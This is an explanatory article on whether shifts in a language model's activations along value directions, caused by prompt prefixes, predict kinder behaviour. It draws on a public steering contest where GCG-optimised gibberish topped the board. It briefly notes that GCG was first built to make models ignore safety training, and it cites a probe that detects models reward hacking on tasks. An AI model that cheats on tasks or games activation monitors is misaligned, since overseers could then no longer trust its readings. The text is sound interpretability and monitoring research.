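# Do shifts in a language model's internal state caused by prompt prefixes predict changes in its behaviour?

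## What does it mean for a prefix to shift a model's internal state along a value direction?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. The model computes these probabilities in many stages, and anyone who runs it on their own hardware can record the numbers at each stage. Some of these numbers vary systematically with properties of the text, such as its sentiment or truthfulness, so researchers treat them as a partly readable record of the model's internal state.

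A prefix is a short text added before an otherwise unchanged prompt, such as "Please be considerate" before a request for feedback on an essay. The prefix changes the numbers inside the model, and it may also change the reply. If the numbers move the way they usually do for kind text, we still need to measure the reply separately to find out whether it is kinder.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

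The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes the next steps. Each token becomes a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its position. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list for every token. The lists at the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token.

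The list of numbers at one layer and one token is called an activation. *i built a public arena where people attack a pro human* (Padia, 2026) uses OLMo-3-32B, an openly released model with 64 layers, in which each activation has a little over 5,000 numbers. A 20-token prompt therefore produces 1,280 activations. "The internal state" means whichever of these the researcher chooses to examine, usually from the last token of the prompt. In models of this kind, a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt.

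Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Two components of the layer add to the stream. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP works on each token separately. A single MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Because every contribution is added, we can think of the state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and of each contribution as moving that point in some direction.

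Activations carry rich information about a model's computations, but a person can't interpret them by looking at the raw numbers (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A value direction is one way to get a single meaningful number from them.

### How researchers make a value direction

To find a value direction, researchers start with a set of contrasting texts. For kindness, a researcher might write a hundred situations, each with a considerate response and a contemptuous one, and match the two for length and topic as closely as possible. The researcher then runs the model on each text and records the activation at the last token in one chosen layer. This gives two sets of points, one for each kind of response, and the researcher looks for the direction that leads from one set to the other.

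The simplest recipe subtracts one average from the other. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, apply it to 256 pairs of texts per concept and then scale the result to length one:

d = (mean of positive activations − mean of negative activations) / (length of that difference)

Suppose a toy model's activations have only three numbers. Two kind texts give (3,1,2) and (5,3,2), with mean (4,2,2). Two unkind texts give (0,1,3) and (2,3,1), with mean (1,2,2). Subtracting the unkind mean from the kind mean gives (3,0,0), and scaling this to length one gives the direction (1,0,0). On average, the kind and unkind texts differ only in the first number.

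The other common recipe trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. A logistic probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

P(kind) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The direction is w scaled to length one.

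The mean difference records everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, while the logistic probe gives most weight to whatever separates them most reliably. The probe can give little weight to a number with a large average difference if that number also varies a great deal within each set. Padia used both methods to make directions for "pro-human values" from a single set of pairs, and the two directions had a cosine of only 0.40 to 0.44, an angle of roughly 65 degrees. That agreement is far better than chance, since two random directions in a space of that size would almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But a prefix could still move a state forward along one direction and backward along the other, so a report that a prefix "moved the model towards kindness" should state how the researcher made the direction.

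Treating a value as a direction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction and that moving along it makes the concept more or less present. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to older work on word vectors, in which the step from "queen" to "king" roughly equals the step from "woman" to "man". Much evidence fits the hypothesis, though Bigelow and colleagues also write that it is unclear precisely why methods that rely on it work. The label "kindness" comes from the researcher who chose the texts used to find the direction, and the direction also reflects whatever else those texts had in common.

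### Projection, cosine and the activation shift

There are two ways to score a state against a direction. The projection is how far the state reaches along the direction. If the direction has length one, computing the projection means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The cosine is the projection divided by the length of the state. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on which way the state points.

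If the direction is (1,0,0) and the state for a prompt on its own is (1,2,2), the state's length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 and its projection onto the direction is 1, so its cosine with the direction is 1/3. Adding a prefix changes the state to (2,2,1). The length is still 3, but the projection is now 2, so the cosine is 2/3. For this prompt, the prefix has shifted the cosine by +1/3, or about 0.33.

| State | Length | Projection | Cosine |
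|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,2), prompt alone | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (2,2,1), with the prefix | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| (2,4,4), first state doubled | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| (1,1,1), second and third numbers halved | 1.73 | 1 | 0.58 |

Doubling every number in the original state doubles its projection but leaves its cosine at 0.33. Measured by projection, a prefix that only made activations larger would therefore look as effective as one that turned them towards kindness. But cosine rises when the other numbers shrink, as in the last row, even though the state has not moved any further along the direction.

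Aparin and Gaintseva found some evidence for preferring the cosine. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probes worked about as well on activations scaled to length one as on raw activations, while probes given only the length stayed near chance. For those concepts, then, the information is in the state's direction. They did not test kindness or similar values, but these probably behave similarly.

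One prompt is too few to score a prefix, since the same words may do one thing before a cooking question and another before a legal one. The activation shift is therefore an average over a set of test prompts:

shift(s) = average over test prompts p of [ cos(h(s + p), d) − cos(h(p), d) ]

Here s is the prefix, s + p is the prefix followed by the prompt, h is the activation at the last token in the chosen layer, and d is the value direction. Padia uses this formula, with 16 neutral test prompts, to rank entries in the Steering Arena, a public contest for prefixes. Subtracting the second cosine matters because prompts differ in their cosine with d even without the prefix. Averaging can hide differences between prompts. Shifts of +0.33, +0.05 and −0.08 on three prompts average to +0.10, which doesn't show that the prefix hardly affected one prompt and moved another away from d.

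### Reading, prompting and steering

People often confuse three operations that involve the same direction. The first is reading, in which a researcher computes a cosine or applies a probe without changing the model's computation. An accurate reading shows that the activation contains information about kindness, but not whether later layers use that information.

The second method, prompting, changes the text. The model then computes different activations in the usual way, and the researcher can measure how far they have moved along the direction. The researcher does not directly control that movement, and a prefix will normally push the state in many other directions too. In the toy example, the first number rose from 1 to 2, but the third also fell from 2 to 1.

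Steering changes the activation directly and leaves the text unchanged. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) writes the steered activation as A + αz, where A is the original activation, z is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Steering the state (1,2,2) with a strength of 1 along (1,0,0) gives (2,2,2), whereas the prefix gave (2,2,1). Both states have a projection of 2, but their cosines differ (0.58 for steering and 0.67 for the prefix), and the later layers will process them differently. Researchers have used steering to change models' sentiment, truthfulness and willingness to refuse requests, but a prefix that produces a similar projection may not have the same effects.

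Heyman and Vandeputte tested this comparison by running a model over the same reply with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. The difference represents the instruction's effect as a vector added at each token. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, but the instruction's effect was strong at some tokens and close to nil at others. This is plausible because later tokens have access to the instruction only through attention, and how much attention draws on earlier text varies widely from token to token. For some formatting instructions, no single direction came close to reproducing the effect, even when its strength could vary by token. Both findings matter for the activation shift because it measures a prefix's effect along only one direction at one token.

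Mishra and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they regard as practical, steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt can produce. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, and the states they lead to are isolated points in a continuous space, so a state displaced by a steering vector has no realistic chance of landing on another of those points. The theorem concerns exact matches, and a prompt might still bring the model close to a steered state. Even so, if steering with a kindness vector makes replies kinder, that does not by itself show that a prefix with the same reading would do so too.

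### Behavioural outcomes and why the link matters

A behavioural outcome is what the model writes, chooses or does, measured without using its activations. For example, people can rate replies for kindness without knowing which prefix the model was given. Heyman and Vandeputte had another language model score replies for a trait such as sycophancy, and separately for coherence. Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether a statement was something they would say, and used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the outcome. "Yes" fitted the personality under study for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that tended to say "Yes" regardless of the statement would not appear to have the personality. None of these measures uses the value direction. If the same direction were used to score both the prefix and the replies, part of the correlation between them would be built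 in.

Shifts along value directions are of practical interest for monitoring. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, and adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Reading activations is one such technique. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a mean-difference direction, made from simple synthetic code examples, that accompanies cheating on tasks. It also describes probes that detect such cheating; Goodfire sells monitors of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, is concerned that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey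 argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly.

A value reading with no connection to behaviour would mislead the people who rely on it. A developer might approve a prefix because the kindness score went up, then ship a product whose replies were as curt as before. It would be worse if the score stayed high while the replies turned cruel, because the developer would have no reason to check them.

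## What does a high activation score show by itself?

Padia's Steering Arena has collected more than 600 prefixes and published an activation shift for each. These results show what kind of text scores high, and how much the score depends on the model, the layer and the effort put into finding the prefix. The score does not measure what the model then writes, which Padia tested separately.

### How the Arena scores a prefix

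Each season of the contest fixes a model, one or more layers, a value direction and a set of test prompts, and scores from different seasons are not comparable. According to the Steering Arena method page, Season 1 used Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16, Season 2 used OLMo-3-32B at layer 24, and Season 3 uses OLMo-3-32B again with an average over four layers. Most published findings, including those Padia reported in June 2026, concern Season 2.

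The Arena uses the base version of OLMo-3-32B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained to continue text, without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. A plain request for kindness may therefore have less effect on it than on a chatbot.

The value direction comes from 135 pairs of responses covering 15 axes, including empathy, fairness, privacy, accountability and trust. The responses in each pair answer the same prompt, but one is more "pro-human" than the other. A language model drafted the pairs, and a large share of them are about work. Padia kept the two responses within about a word of each other in length, on average, and avoided making the worse one cartoonishly bad. He recorded the activation at the last token of each response, subtracted the worse response's activation from the better one's, and trained a logistic probe on the differences. The subtraction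 cancels much of the shared prompt's effect on the activations.

The resulting direction d could still contain some sentiment or length. To remove these, Padia estimated a separate direction v for each and subtracted the part of d that lay along it:

d_new = d − (d · v) v

He then rescaled the result to length one and froze it for the season.

Anyone can submit a short text. The server places it before 16 neutral prompts and uses the formula given earlier to compute the average change in cosine with d, which is the entry's signed score. The pro-human board lists the most positive scores first and the anti-human board lists the most negative first, so a high place on the anti-human board means only that the text moved the model's state far in the negative direction along d.

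With no prefix, the model's state in Season 2 was almost perpendicular to the direction, with an average cosine of 0.0067 (an angle of 89.6 degrees). The eventual pro-human leader raised the cosine by 0.1077, which brings the angle to about 83 degrees. That increase is nearly eight times the typical cosine between two random directions in this space (1/√5120, or about 0.014), but the state is still mostly perpendicular to the direction.

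### What the confound checks can rule out

In every pair that Padia kept out of training, the better response lay further along d than the worse one. The same was true at all five layers he tested in June 2026, including layers where steering had almost no effect, and at all 64 layers for Season 3. But a direction for cheerfulness would pass the same test if the better response also tended to be more cheerful.

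To check whether the Season 2 direction, d, still contained sentiment, Padia built a new sentiment direction from unrelated positive and negative texts. Its cosine with d was 0.0003, and a similar check for length gave 0.0011. He had already subtracted sentiment and length from d, so the original data would have given near-zero results automatically. The results on independent texts show that the subtraction removed more than the quirks of one set of examples. A cheerful prefix could still have a nonzero score, because it moves the state in many directions at once and some of that movement may fall along d.

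Padia worried most that a probe could do well just by detecting action. In many training pairs, the better response does something constructive while the worse one avoids acting. That contrast alone separates the pairs with a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. In Season 2, the cosine between d and an action direction was 0.15, about ten times the chance level, though the two directions were still nearly perpendicular, at 81 degrees. Padia subtracted this overlap for Season 3, which brought the cosine down to 0.004.

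Six "value-flip" pairs test the same worry more directly. The two sentences in each pair are equally active and assertive, and differ only in how they treat people. For example, one sentence recommends confronting an issue and treating everyone with respect, while its partner recommends confronting the issue and humiliating everyone publicly. The kind sentence scored higher on the Season 2 direction in all six pairs, which would happen by chance once in 64 tries. The gap was about 0.72 times as large as in the training pairs. A direction that detected only action should not have produced this result, but one that detected politeness might have, since respectful treatment is also polite. The sample is also small, and the pairs came from the person who made the direction.

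There has been less reason for one doubt about the direction since June 2026. Padia had listed the low cosine (about 0.4) between the mean-difference and logistic directions as an open problem. The Steering Arena limitations page now withdraws the claim, because the mean-difference direction behaved the same as the logistic one in a re-test with the analysis fixed in advance. For the Season 3 direction, the cosine between the two is 0.738. Two quite different directions can give similar readings if they differ mainly along dimensions where activations hardly vary, which may be what happened here.

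The value-flip pairs and the held-out pairs consist of ordinary sentences. They support reading d as a contrast between kind and cruel treatment in the kind of text people normally write, but contestants could also submit text unlike that.

### How unreadable strings came to lead the board

Padia had expected thoughtful writing about values to score well. In June 2026, when the Season 2 board had about 170 entries, the top pro-human prefix was a sentence telling the model to answer with the understanding that human beings are infinitely valuable. But the string `.) {}` was already in 17th place, ahead of "be kind and honest".

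By September 2026, unreadable strings held the top 36 places among roughly 600 submissions, according to Ai2's *What a crowdsourced game revealed about steering Olmo 3*. One of them was `Undert! AH :-) Rog Appl)`. The best entry in plain English was a misspelt instruction to respond with kindness, respect, compassion and love. It came 37th, with a score about 2.7 times lower than the leader's. The Steering Arena study of generated text lists Season 2 scores for several prefixes:

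| Prefix | Season 2 score |
|---|---|
| Top pro-human entry, an optimised string | +0.1077 |
| Best readable kindness instruction | +0.0403 |
| Nonsense syllables | +0.0071 |
| Fluent Italian | +0.0014 |
| Explicit instruction to be cruel | −0.0274 |
| "You are two months old." | −0.0317 |
| Top anti-human entry | −0.1291 |

The nonsense syllables and the Italian text barely moved the state along d, so oddness alone does not give a prefix a high score. In the lower half of the table, a harmless remark about the model's age scored as more anti-human than an order to be cruel. So even among readable sentences, the order of the scores can differ from how any reader would rank them by cruelty.

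The highest-scoring prefixes are unreadable partly because there are far more possible strings than sentences. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different strings of 20 tokens, and sentences about kindness are a minute fraction of them. The highest score among all strings can't be lower than the highest among sentences, and with so many more candidates it is probably considerably higher. A sentence also needs some of its tokens for grammar, while an arbitrary string can use every token to shift the model's state. The top pro-human entry has 19 words, including three first names, "hurt", "calm" and "misunderstanding". It is gibberish to a person, but some of its words are obviously related to feelings and other people.

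Nobody could try 10^100 strings, so the leading entries came from a guided search. Jesse Li, a contestant, optimised the score with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method its inventors first used to find text that makes a model ignore its safety training. *ADAPT* (2026) explains how GCG works. The program writes each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the model's table of token vectors gives the same vector as a lookup would. Unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, so the program can calculate how the result would change if it mixed in a little of another token.

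Suppose the program wants to minimise a loss, here the negative of the Arena score. Let g_i be the slope for the current token at some position and g_j the slope for a possible replacement. Then

change in loss from the swap ≈ g_j − g_i

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token at every position, which is 2 million possible swaps for 20 positions and 100,000 tokens. The estimate is rough because a slope describes only small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The program therefore picks a position at random, draws a batch of replacements from the most promising tokens, runs the model on each to get its actual loss, keeps the best and repeats the process. Ai2 describes successive entries on the board that differed by a single token, as expected from such a search.

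GCG can find inputs that maximise a chosen activation, but it does not enforce fluency. *ContextBench* (2025) points out this limitation and develops more fluent alternatives. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used GCG to maximise a quite different score, the rating that a reward model (a model trained to grade replies) gives to an answer. Many of the highest-rated answers it found were also ungrammatical.

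Li's results suggest a rough scaling law in which the score rises with the number of tokens in the string and with the logarithm of the number of candidates the search tries. If the law holds, going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 adds about as much to the score as going from 10,000 to 100,000. A high score would then partly reflect how much computing time the search used. An early calibration for Season 2 put the top entry at +0.0355, about a third of what the leading optimised string later reached on the same model and direction.

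Padia has not run the same search against a random direction, which he calls the biggest gap in his study. If GCG could also raise the cosine with an arbitrary direction by 0.1, the +0.1077 increase would reflect the power of the search and be little evidence about kindness. He also told Ai2 that exposing a metric immediately makes it an optimization target.

### How much of the movement lies along the direction

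When the punctuation strings first scored well, Padia guessed that they were moving the model's internal state at random and that some of this movement happened to fall along d. To test this, he derived a specificity score, which compares movement along d with movement along a typical random direction.

For each test prompt p, scale the activations with and without the prefix to length one and subtract:

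δ_p = h(s + p)/|h(s + p)| − h(p)/|h(p)|

The Arena score is then the average of δ_p · d over the prompts, which equals δ̄ · d, where δ̄ is the average displacement. Now replace d with a random direction u of length one in a space of H dimensions. On average δ_p · u is zero. Its variance is |δ_p|²/H, because the squared length of δ_p is spread evenly over H dimensions. If r is the root-mean-square length of the displacements across the prompts, the pooled standard deviation is r/√H. Dividing the score by it gives

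z = (δ̄ · d) / (r/√H) = √H × cos(δ̄, d) × (|δ̄|/r)

The last factor, coherence, equals 1 when the prefix moves the state the same way for every prompt, and approaches 0 when the movements cancel. A prefix therefore gets a high z only if it moves the state consistently across prompts and along d. OLMo-3-32B has H = 5120, so z can't exceed √5120, or about 71.6.

The punctuation strings rose when Padia re-ranked the list by z in June 2026, although he had predicted that they would drop. The string `.) {}` went from 17th place to 10th, and the single word "hell" went from 69th to 20th. The punctuation strings moved the state consistently across all 16 prompts, not randomly as he had guessed. The correlation between z and the ordinary score was 0.934. Since z is the score multiplied by √H/r, a correlation that high suggests that r differs fairly little between prefixes and that z adds little information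 to the score. Padia kept z as an extra column but did not rank by it.

The size of z is more informative than the ranking. The maximum possible z is 71.6, but no entry in June 2026 exceeded 2.0. Cosine times coherence was therefore at most 2.0/71.6, or about 0.028. The square of that is about 0.0008, so consistent movement along d accounted for less than 0.1% of the squared displacement. The rest was movement in other directions or movement that cancelled between prompts.

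We can estimate the size of that other movement. The leading sentence at the time scored about +0.03. For its z to be no more than 2.0, r must be at least 0.03 × 71.6/2.0, or about 1.07. Two states of length one that lie 1.07 apart form an angle of about 65 degrees. So the prefix typically turned the state by roughly 65 degrees or more, but changed its angle with d by less than 2 degrees. If the model's replies changed after such a prefix, the score would not measure most of what happened inside the model.

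A z of 2.0 is also weak evidence that a prefix's effect is specific to d. If 170 prefixes each moved the state consistently but in a random direction, the chance that at least one would reach a z above 2 is about 98 percent. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since real displacements probably occupy a small part of the space and are far from random within it. The most negative z values in June also belonged to plainly hostile sentences, which random movement would not explain. These results describe the board before optimised strings dominated it.

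### Whether scores carry over to other models

If a prefix scores high only because of a quirk in one model, it should not score high on another. In June 2026, Padia used the same 135 pairs to make new directions for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, then scored 80 entries from the Season 2 board on both models (the top 30 from each end and 20 from the middle). Across the 80 entries, the rank correlations between models ran from about 0.45 to 0.61, so the direction in which a prefix pushes is fairly consistent across models.

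| Season 2 entries | Same sign on both Llama models | Rank correlation, OLMo and Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 pro-human | 33% | −0.45 |
| Top 30 anti-human | 80% | +0.43 |
| Middle 20 | 0% | about 0 |

"Humans are evil.", at the bottom of the board, scored negative on all three models, while the leading sentences about the infinite value of human beings scored about +0.03 on OLMo and below zero on Llama-70B. Signs matched on both Llama models for 33 percent of entries, hardly better than the 25 percent expected from two independent coin flips. Strings of symbols carried over about as often as prose, contrary to Padia's guess that only prose would, so a reader can't tell from how a prefix looks whether its score is specific to one model.

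Padia suspects that models share a representation of contempt more closely than one of extreme kindness. Some of the figures could also be explained if almost any prefix lowers the cosine a little on the Llama models. Anti-human entries would then keep their sign automatically, and pro-human ones would tend to lose theirs. This could also explain why none of the middle 20 entries kept its sign on both models, when about five would have done so by chance. But lowering every cosine by the same amount would not change the rankings, and the ranking within the top 30 pro-human entries was partly reversed on Llama-70B. Scoring neutral prefixes of similar length on all three models would help to separate the two explanations.

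Agreement between models is stronger evidence than a high score on one of them, but all three directions come from the same pairs. If those pairs contrast politeness with rudeness more than kindness with cruelty, the three models' scores could agree closely because they all measure politeness rather than kindness.

### Scoring several layers at once

The Season 2 leader was an optimised string found by a search against layer 24 alone. For Season 3, later in 2026, Padia tried to make this kind of search harder by averaging the shift over layers 19, 23, 27 and 31, using one direction for all four. He then rescored all 618 Season 2 entries under the new rule. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between old and new scores, and the same string stayed first.

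Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar states. The four chosen layers are on either side of the one the search targeted, and a string that moves layer 24 along d will generally move layers 23 and 27 as well.

Season 3 also reports a second score, which does not affect the ranking. It uses a separate direction for each of layers 15, 23, 31 and 39, and equals the lowest of the four cosines with the prefix minus the lowest without it. Suppose all four layers start at the same cosine, and an optimised string raises it by 0.10, 0.12, 0.08 and 0, while a kind sentence raises it by 0.03 at each layer. The string has the larger average shift (0.075 against 0.03), but the sentence has the higher second score (0.03 against 0). Across the 618 entries, the second score correlated at 0.84 with the Season 2 scores. Its top 20 included 10 readable English entries,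 while the top 20 on the ranked score included none.

This is an improvement, but a fairly easy one, because the strings had been built to raise the first score, not the second. A search could also target the lowest of the four cosines, and half of the top 20 were unreadable even without such a search. For now, the gap between the two columns is useful for judging individual entries. If a prefix has a high first score and a second score near zero, the high score probably depends on something specific to a few neighbouring layers.

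## What would count as the shift predicting behaviour?

Saying that the activation shift "predicts" kinder replies could mean only that one high-scoring prefix made replies kinder, or it could mean that developers can use the score instead of testing the replies. The four claims below are possible meanings, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Meaning | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
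| Change | A prefix with a large shift also changes behaviour | Blind ratings of replies with and without that prefix |
| Correlation | Across many prefixes, larger shifts go with larger changes in behaviour | Both measures for many prefixes, including some with small or negative shifts |
| Forecast | The shift predicts the change for new prefixes, tasks and models better than reading the prefix does | Predictions made in advance, and a rival prediction from the text alone |
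| Mediation | The prefix changes behaviour by way of the shift | Experiments that alter the shift separately from the prefix's other effects |

The order is only rough, because a shift could predict behaviour without being how the prefix changes it, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. The prefix could also change behaviour entirely through the shift, but the shift might still predict behaviour poorly if researchers can't measure it precisely.

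### Why one successful prefix isn't enough

The Arena's leading pro-human string is a successful prefix. In the Steering Arena study of generated text, a human rater compared continuations with and without the string, not knowing which was which, and preferred the one with the string 14 times to 2. This is good evidence for the change claim, because if the string made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur in only about one in 240 repeats of the test.

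But using the string differs from having no prefix in many ways besides the shift. The string is long and unreadable, includes some emotional words, and moves the model's state in directions other than d. Any of these could explain the kinder continuations equally well. The two control prefixes with scores near zero, nonsense syllables and fluent Italian, had no clear effect, so it's unlikely that just any odd prefix would have worked, but this doesn't rule out the other explanations. A plot of behaviour against shift would have one point far to the right and two near zero, and we could draw a line through them whether or not the shift mattered.

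### Correlation across replies and across prefixes

More data helps only if the researcher correlates the right things. Suppose someone records the cosine with d and a kindness rating out of ten for two prompts, each with and without a prefix:

| Prompt | Prefix | Cosine | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is grieving | No | 0.05 | 8 |
| A friend is grieving | Yes | 0.08 | 8 |
| A neighbour took the parking space | No | 0.01 | 3 |
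| A neighbour took the parking space | Yes | 0.04 | 3 |

The correlation across these four replies is 0.8, but the prefix raised the cosine by 0.03 for both prompts and changed neither rating. The correlation comes entirely from the prompts, because the grief prompt gets kinder replies and also has a higher cosine. A test of the correlation claim should use one point per prefix, plotting its average shift against its average change in behaviour.

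Medicine has a well-documented case of this mistake. Doctors often use a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that stands in for a later outcome such as survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients, in which the surrogate was the absence of remaining tumour after drug treatment. Patients who reached it had less than half the rate of relapse and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the drugs' effects on the surrogate explained only 3 percent of the variation between trials in their effects on those events. Patients with less dangerous cancers can do well on both measures whichever drug they get, just as the grieving friend gets a kind reply with or without the prefix.

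The standard of comparing effects between treatments can be met. For one class of drugs given after breast cancer surgery, Buyse and colleagues report that effects on disease-free survival explained 85 percent of the variation in effects on overall survival. Here a prefix corresponds to a drug and a prompt to a patient, so a correlation across replies can't establish the correlation claim, however many replies it includes.

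### How noise hides a real link

Both measures contain errors. The shift depends on which test prompts the researcher happened to use, and the behavioural rating depends on the prompts and the raters. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that reflects real differences between prefixes. If the errors are random and unrelated to each other, they leave the covariance between the two measures unchanged on average, but they increase the spread of each measure. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it shrinks:

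observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of shift × reliability of behaviour)

With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.6 × √0.35, or about 0.35. The variance the two measures share would fall from 36 percent to about 13 percent. Even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.59. In a study of 30 prefixes, a correlation has to reach 0.36 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the study would miss a fairly strong true correlation of 0.6 about half the time.

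A reliability of 0.5 for behaviour is plausible. In the Steering Arena study, one language model judge gave the same 50 unprefixed texts an average rating of 2.77 when it saw them beside one set of continuations and 3.39 when it saw them beside another. That difference of 0.62 is larger than the leading string's kindness gain from the same judge, which was 0.556 after Padia corrected for the drift. More ratings would average out the random part of such errors, but not a bias that affects every rating of one prefix.

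A low correlation is therefore weak evidence against a link unless the researcher also reports how reliable the measurements are. A high correlation can also mislead, because the two measurements can share errors. For example, if longer prefixes tended to produce larger shifts and longer replies, and raters mistook length for kindness, the correlation would be too high.

### Beating someone who reads the prefix

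Anyone can guess that the prefix "respond with compassion" will make replies kinder. A shift that only agrees with this guess is no use for forecasting, because reading the prefix takes less work than recording activations. Researchers therefore need a baseline prediction of the prefix's effect, made by, for example, a person or a language model that sees only the prefix. They can then check whether adding the shift to that prediction reduces the error on prefixes not used for fitting.

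*Neural Transparency* (2025) shows how easy it is to test whether a shift follows the prompt instead of whether it predicts behaviour. The study generated system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot) at five levels of a trait, with five prompts per level, and tested how well the levels explained an activation score. The relationship was linear, which is a good manipulation check because it shows that the score follows what the prompts ask for. But a reader can already see that from the prompts, and the regression doesn't include the model's later behaviour.

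*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer test. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions again with an extra option to abstain. The earlier confidence explained abstention much better than ten numbers summarising the text of the question, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit from 0 to 1) of 0.106 against 0.017. So a measurement taken from the model can help predict its later behaviour in ways that a summary of the text can't. But the researchers fitted and compared these predictors on the same questions, and a capable reader could predict more from the text than a ten-number summary does. They also measured confidence from output probabilities, not from activations along a direction.

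New tasks are a harder test than new prefixes. Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, points out that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single chat replies, although developers increasingly use the same models as agents that call tools. Activation shifts probably have the same weakness. A shift measured before a one-line reply may be a poor predictor of behaviour at the twentieth step of a task, when the model wrote most of the text it is processing.

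### Mediation

To test whether the shift carries the effect, we need to split the effect into parts. Let X be 1 if the prompt has the prefix and 0 if not, M the cosine with d, and Y the kindness rating. *Inference in group sequential designs with causal mechanisms* sets out the standard equations:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

The i terms are constants and the e terms are variation from other sources. Here a is the shift that the prefix causes, b is the change in rating for each unit of M when X stays the same, and c′ is the prefix's effect by every other route. Putting the expression for M into the equation for Y gives X a total coefficient of c′ + ab. Therefore:

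total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Suppose a prefix raises the cosine by 0.04 and the kindness rating by 0.6. If b is 10, the shift contributes 0.4 of that increase and other routes contribute 0.2. If b is 0, all 0.6 comes from other routes. The researcher sees the same shift and the same improvement in both cases.

The other routes are plausible in a language model because the prefix stays in the prompt while the model writes, so attention can draw on the words "be considerate" at every new token. The model could follow that instruction without using the position along d that the researcher recorded at the end of the prompt. Psychologists have found a similar problem in people. Interventions that changed implicit measures of attitude often did not change behaviour to match.

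Adding the prefix to randomly chosen prompts gives sound estimates of a and of the total effect, but not of b, because it doesn't randomise M. In the parking-space table, for example, the rating rises by 5 as the cosine rises by 0.04 with the prefix held fixed, so the estimate of b is 125. Multiplying by the shift of 0.03 gives an indirect effect of +3.75. Since the prefix had no total effect, the equations then give a direct effect of −3.75 to cancel it, although neither effect exists. Comparing each prompt only with itself would fix this example, but the prefix changes many things inside the model along with M, and one of those could be moving the rating instead. *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), a paper on mediation in psychology, warns that even experiments can't overcome some of these problems.

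Noise in M causes a different error. If 30 percent of the variation in M within each condition is measurement noise, the estimate of b shrinks by 30 percent, and an effect that runs entirely through the shift appears only 70 percent mediated. *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding*, a paper on mediation in clinical trials, notes that researchers rarely discuss this problem.

Kumaran and colleagues ran a full mediation analysis on another model, Gemma 3 27B. They steered it towards high or low confidence and compared each question with its own unsteered baseline. Abstention fell from 66.5 percent under the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0 percent under the strongest high-confidence steering. The total effect on the log-odds of abstaining was −0.82 per unit of steering strength. The part that acted through confidence, by moving probability from the abstain option to the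 real answers, was −0.55, or 67 percent of the total. A change in how readily the model abstained at a given confidence contributed −0.22, and a direct effect of −0.32 remained. These parts add up to −1.09 rather than −0.82 because the decomposition is exact only for linear equations, so the 67 percent is approximate.

A bigger reason to be careful with the 67 percent is that the mediator was about as close to the outcome as a mediator can be. The model always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every answer. The mediator was the change in the margin between abstaining and the most probable answer. A kindness direction in a middle layer is much further from the finished reply, so 67 percent there would be more impressive.

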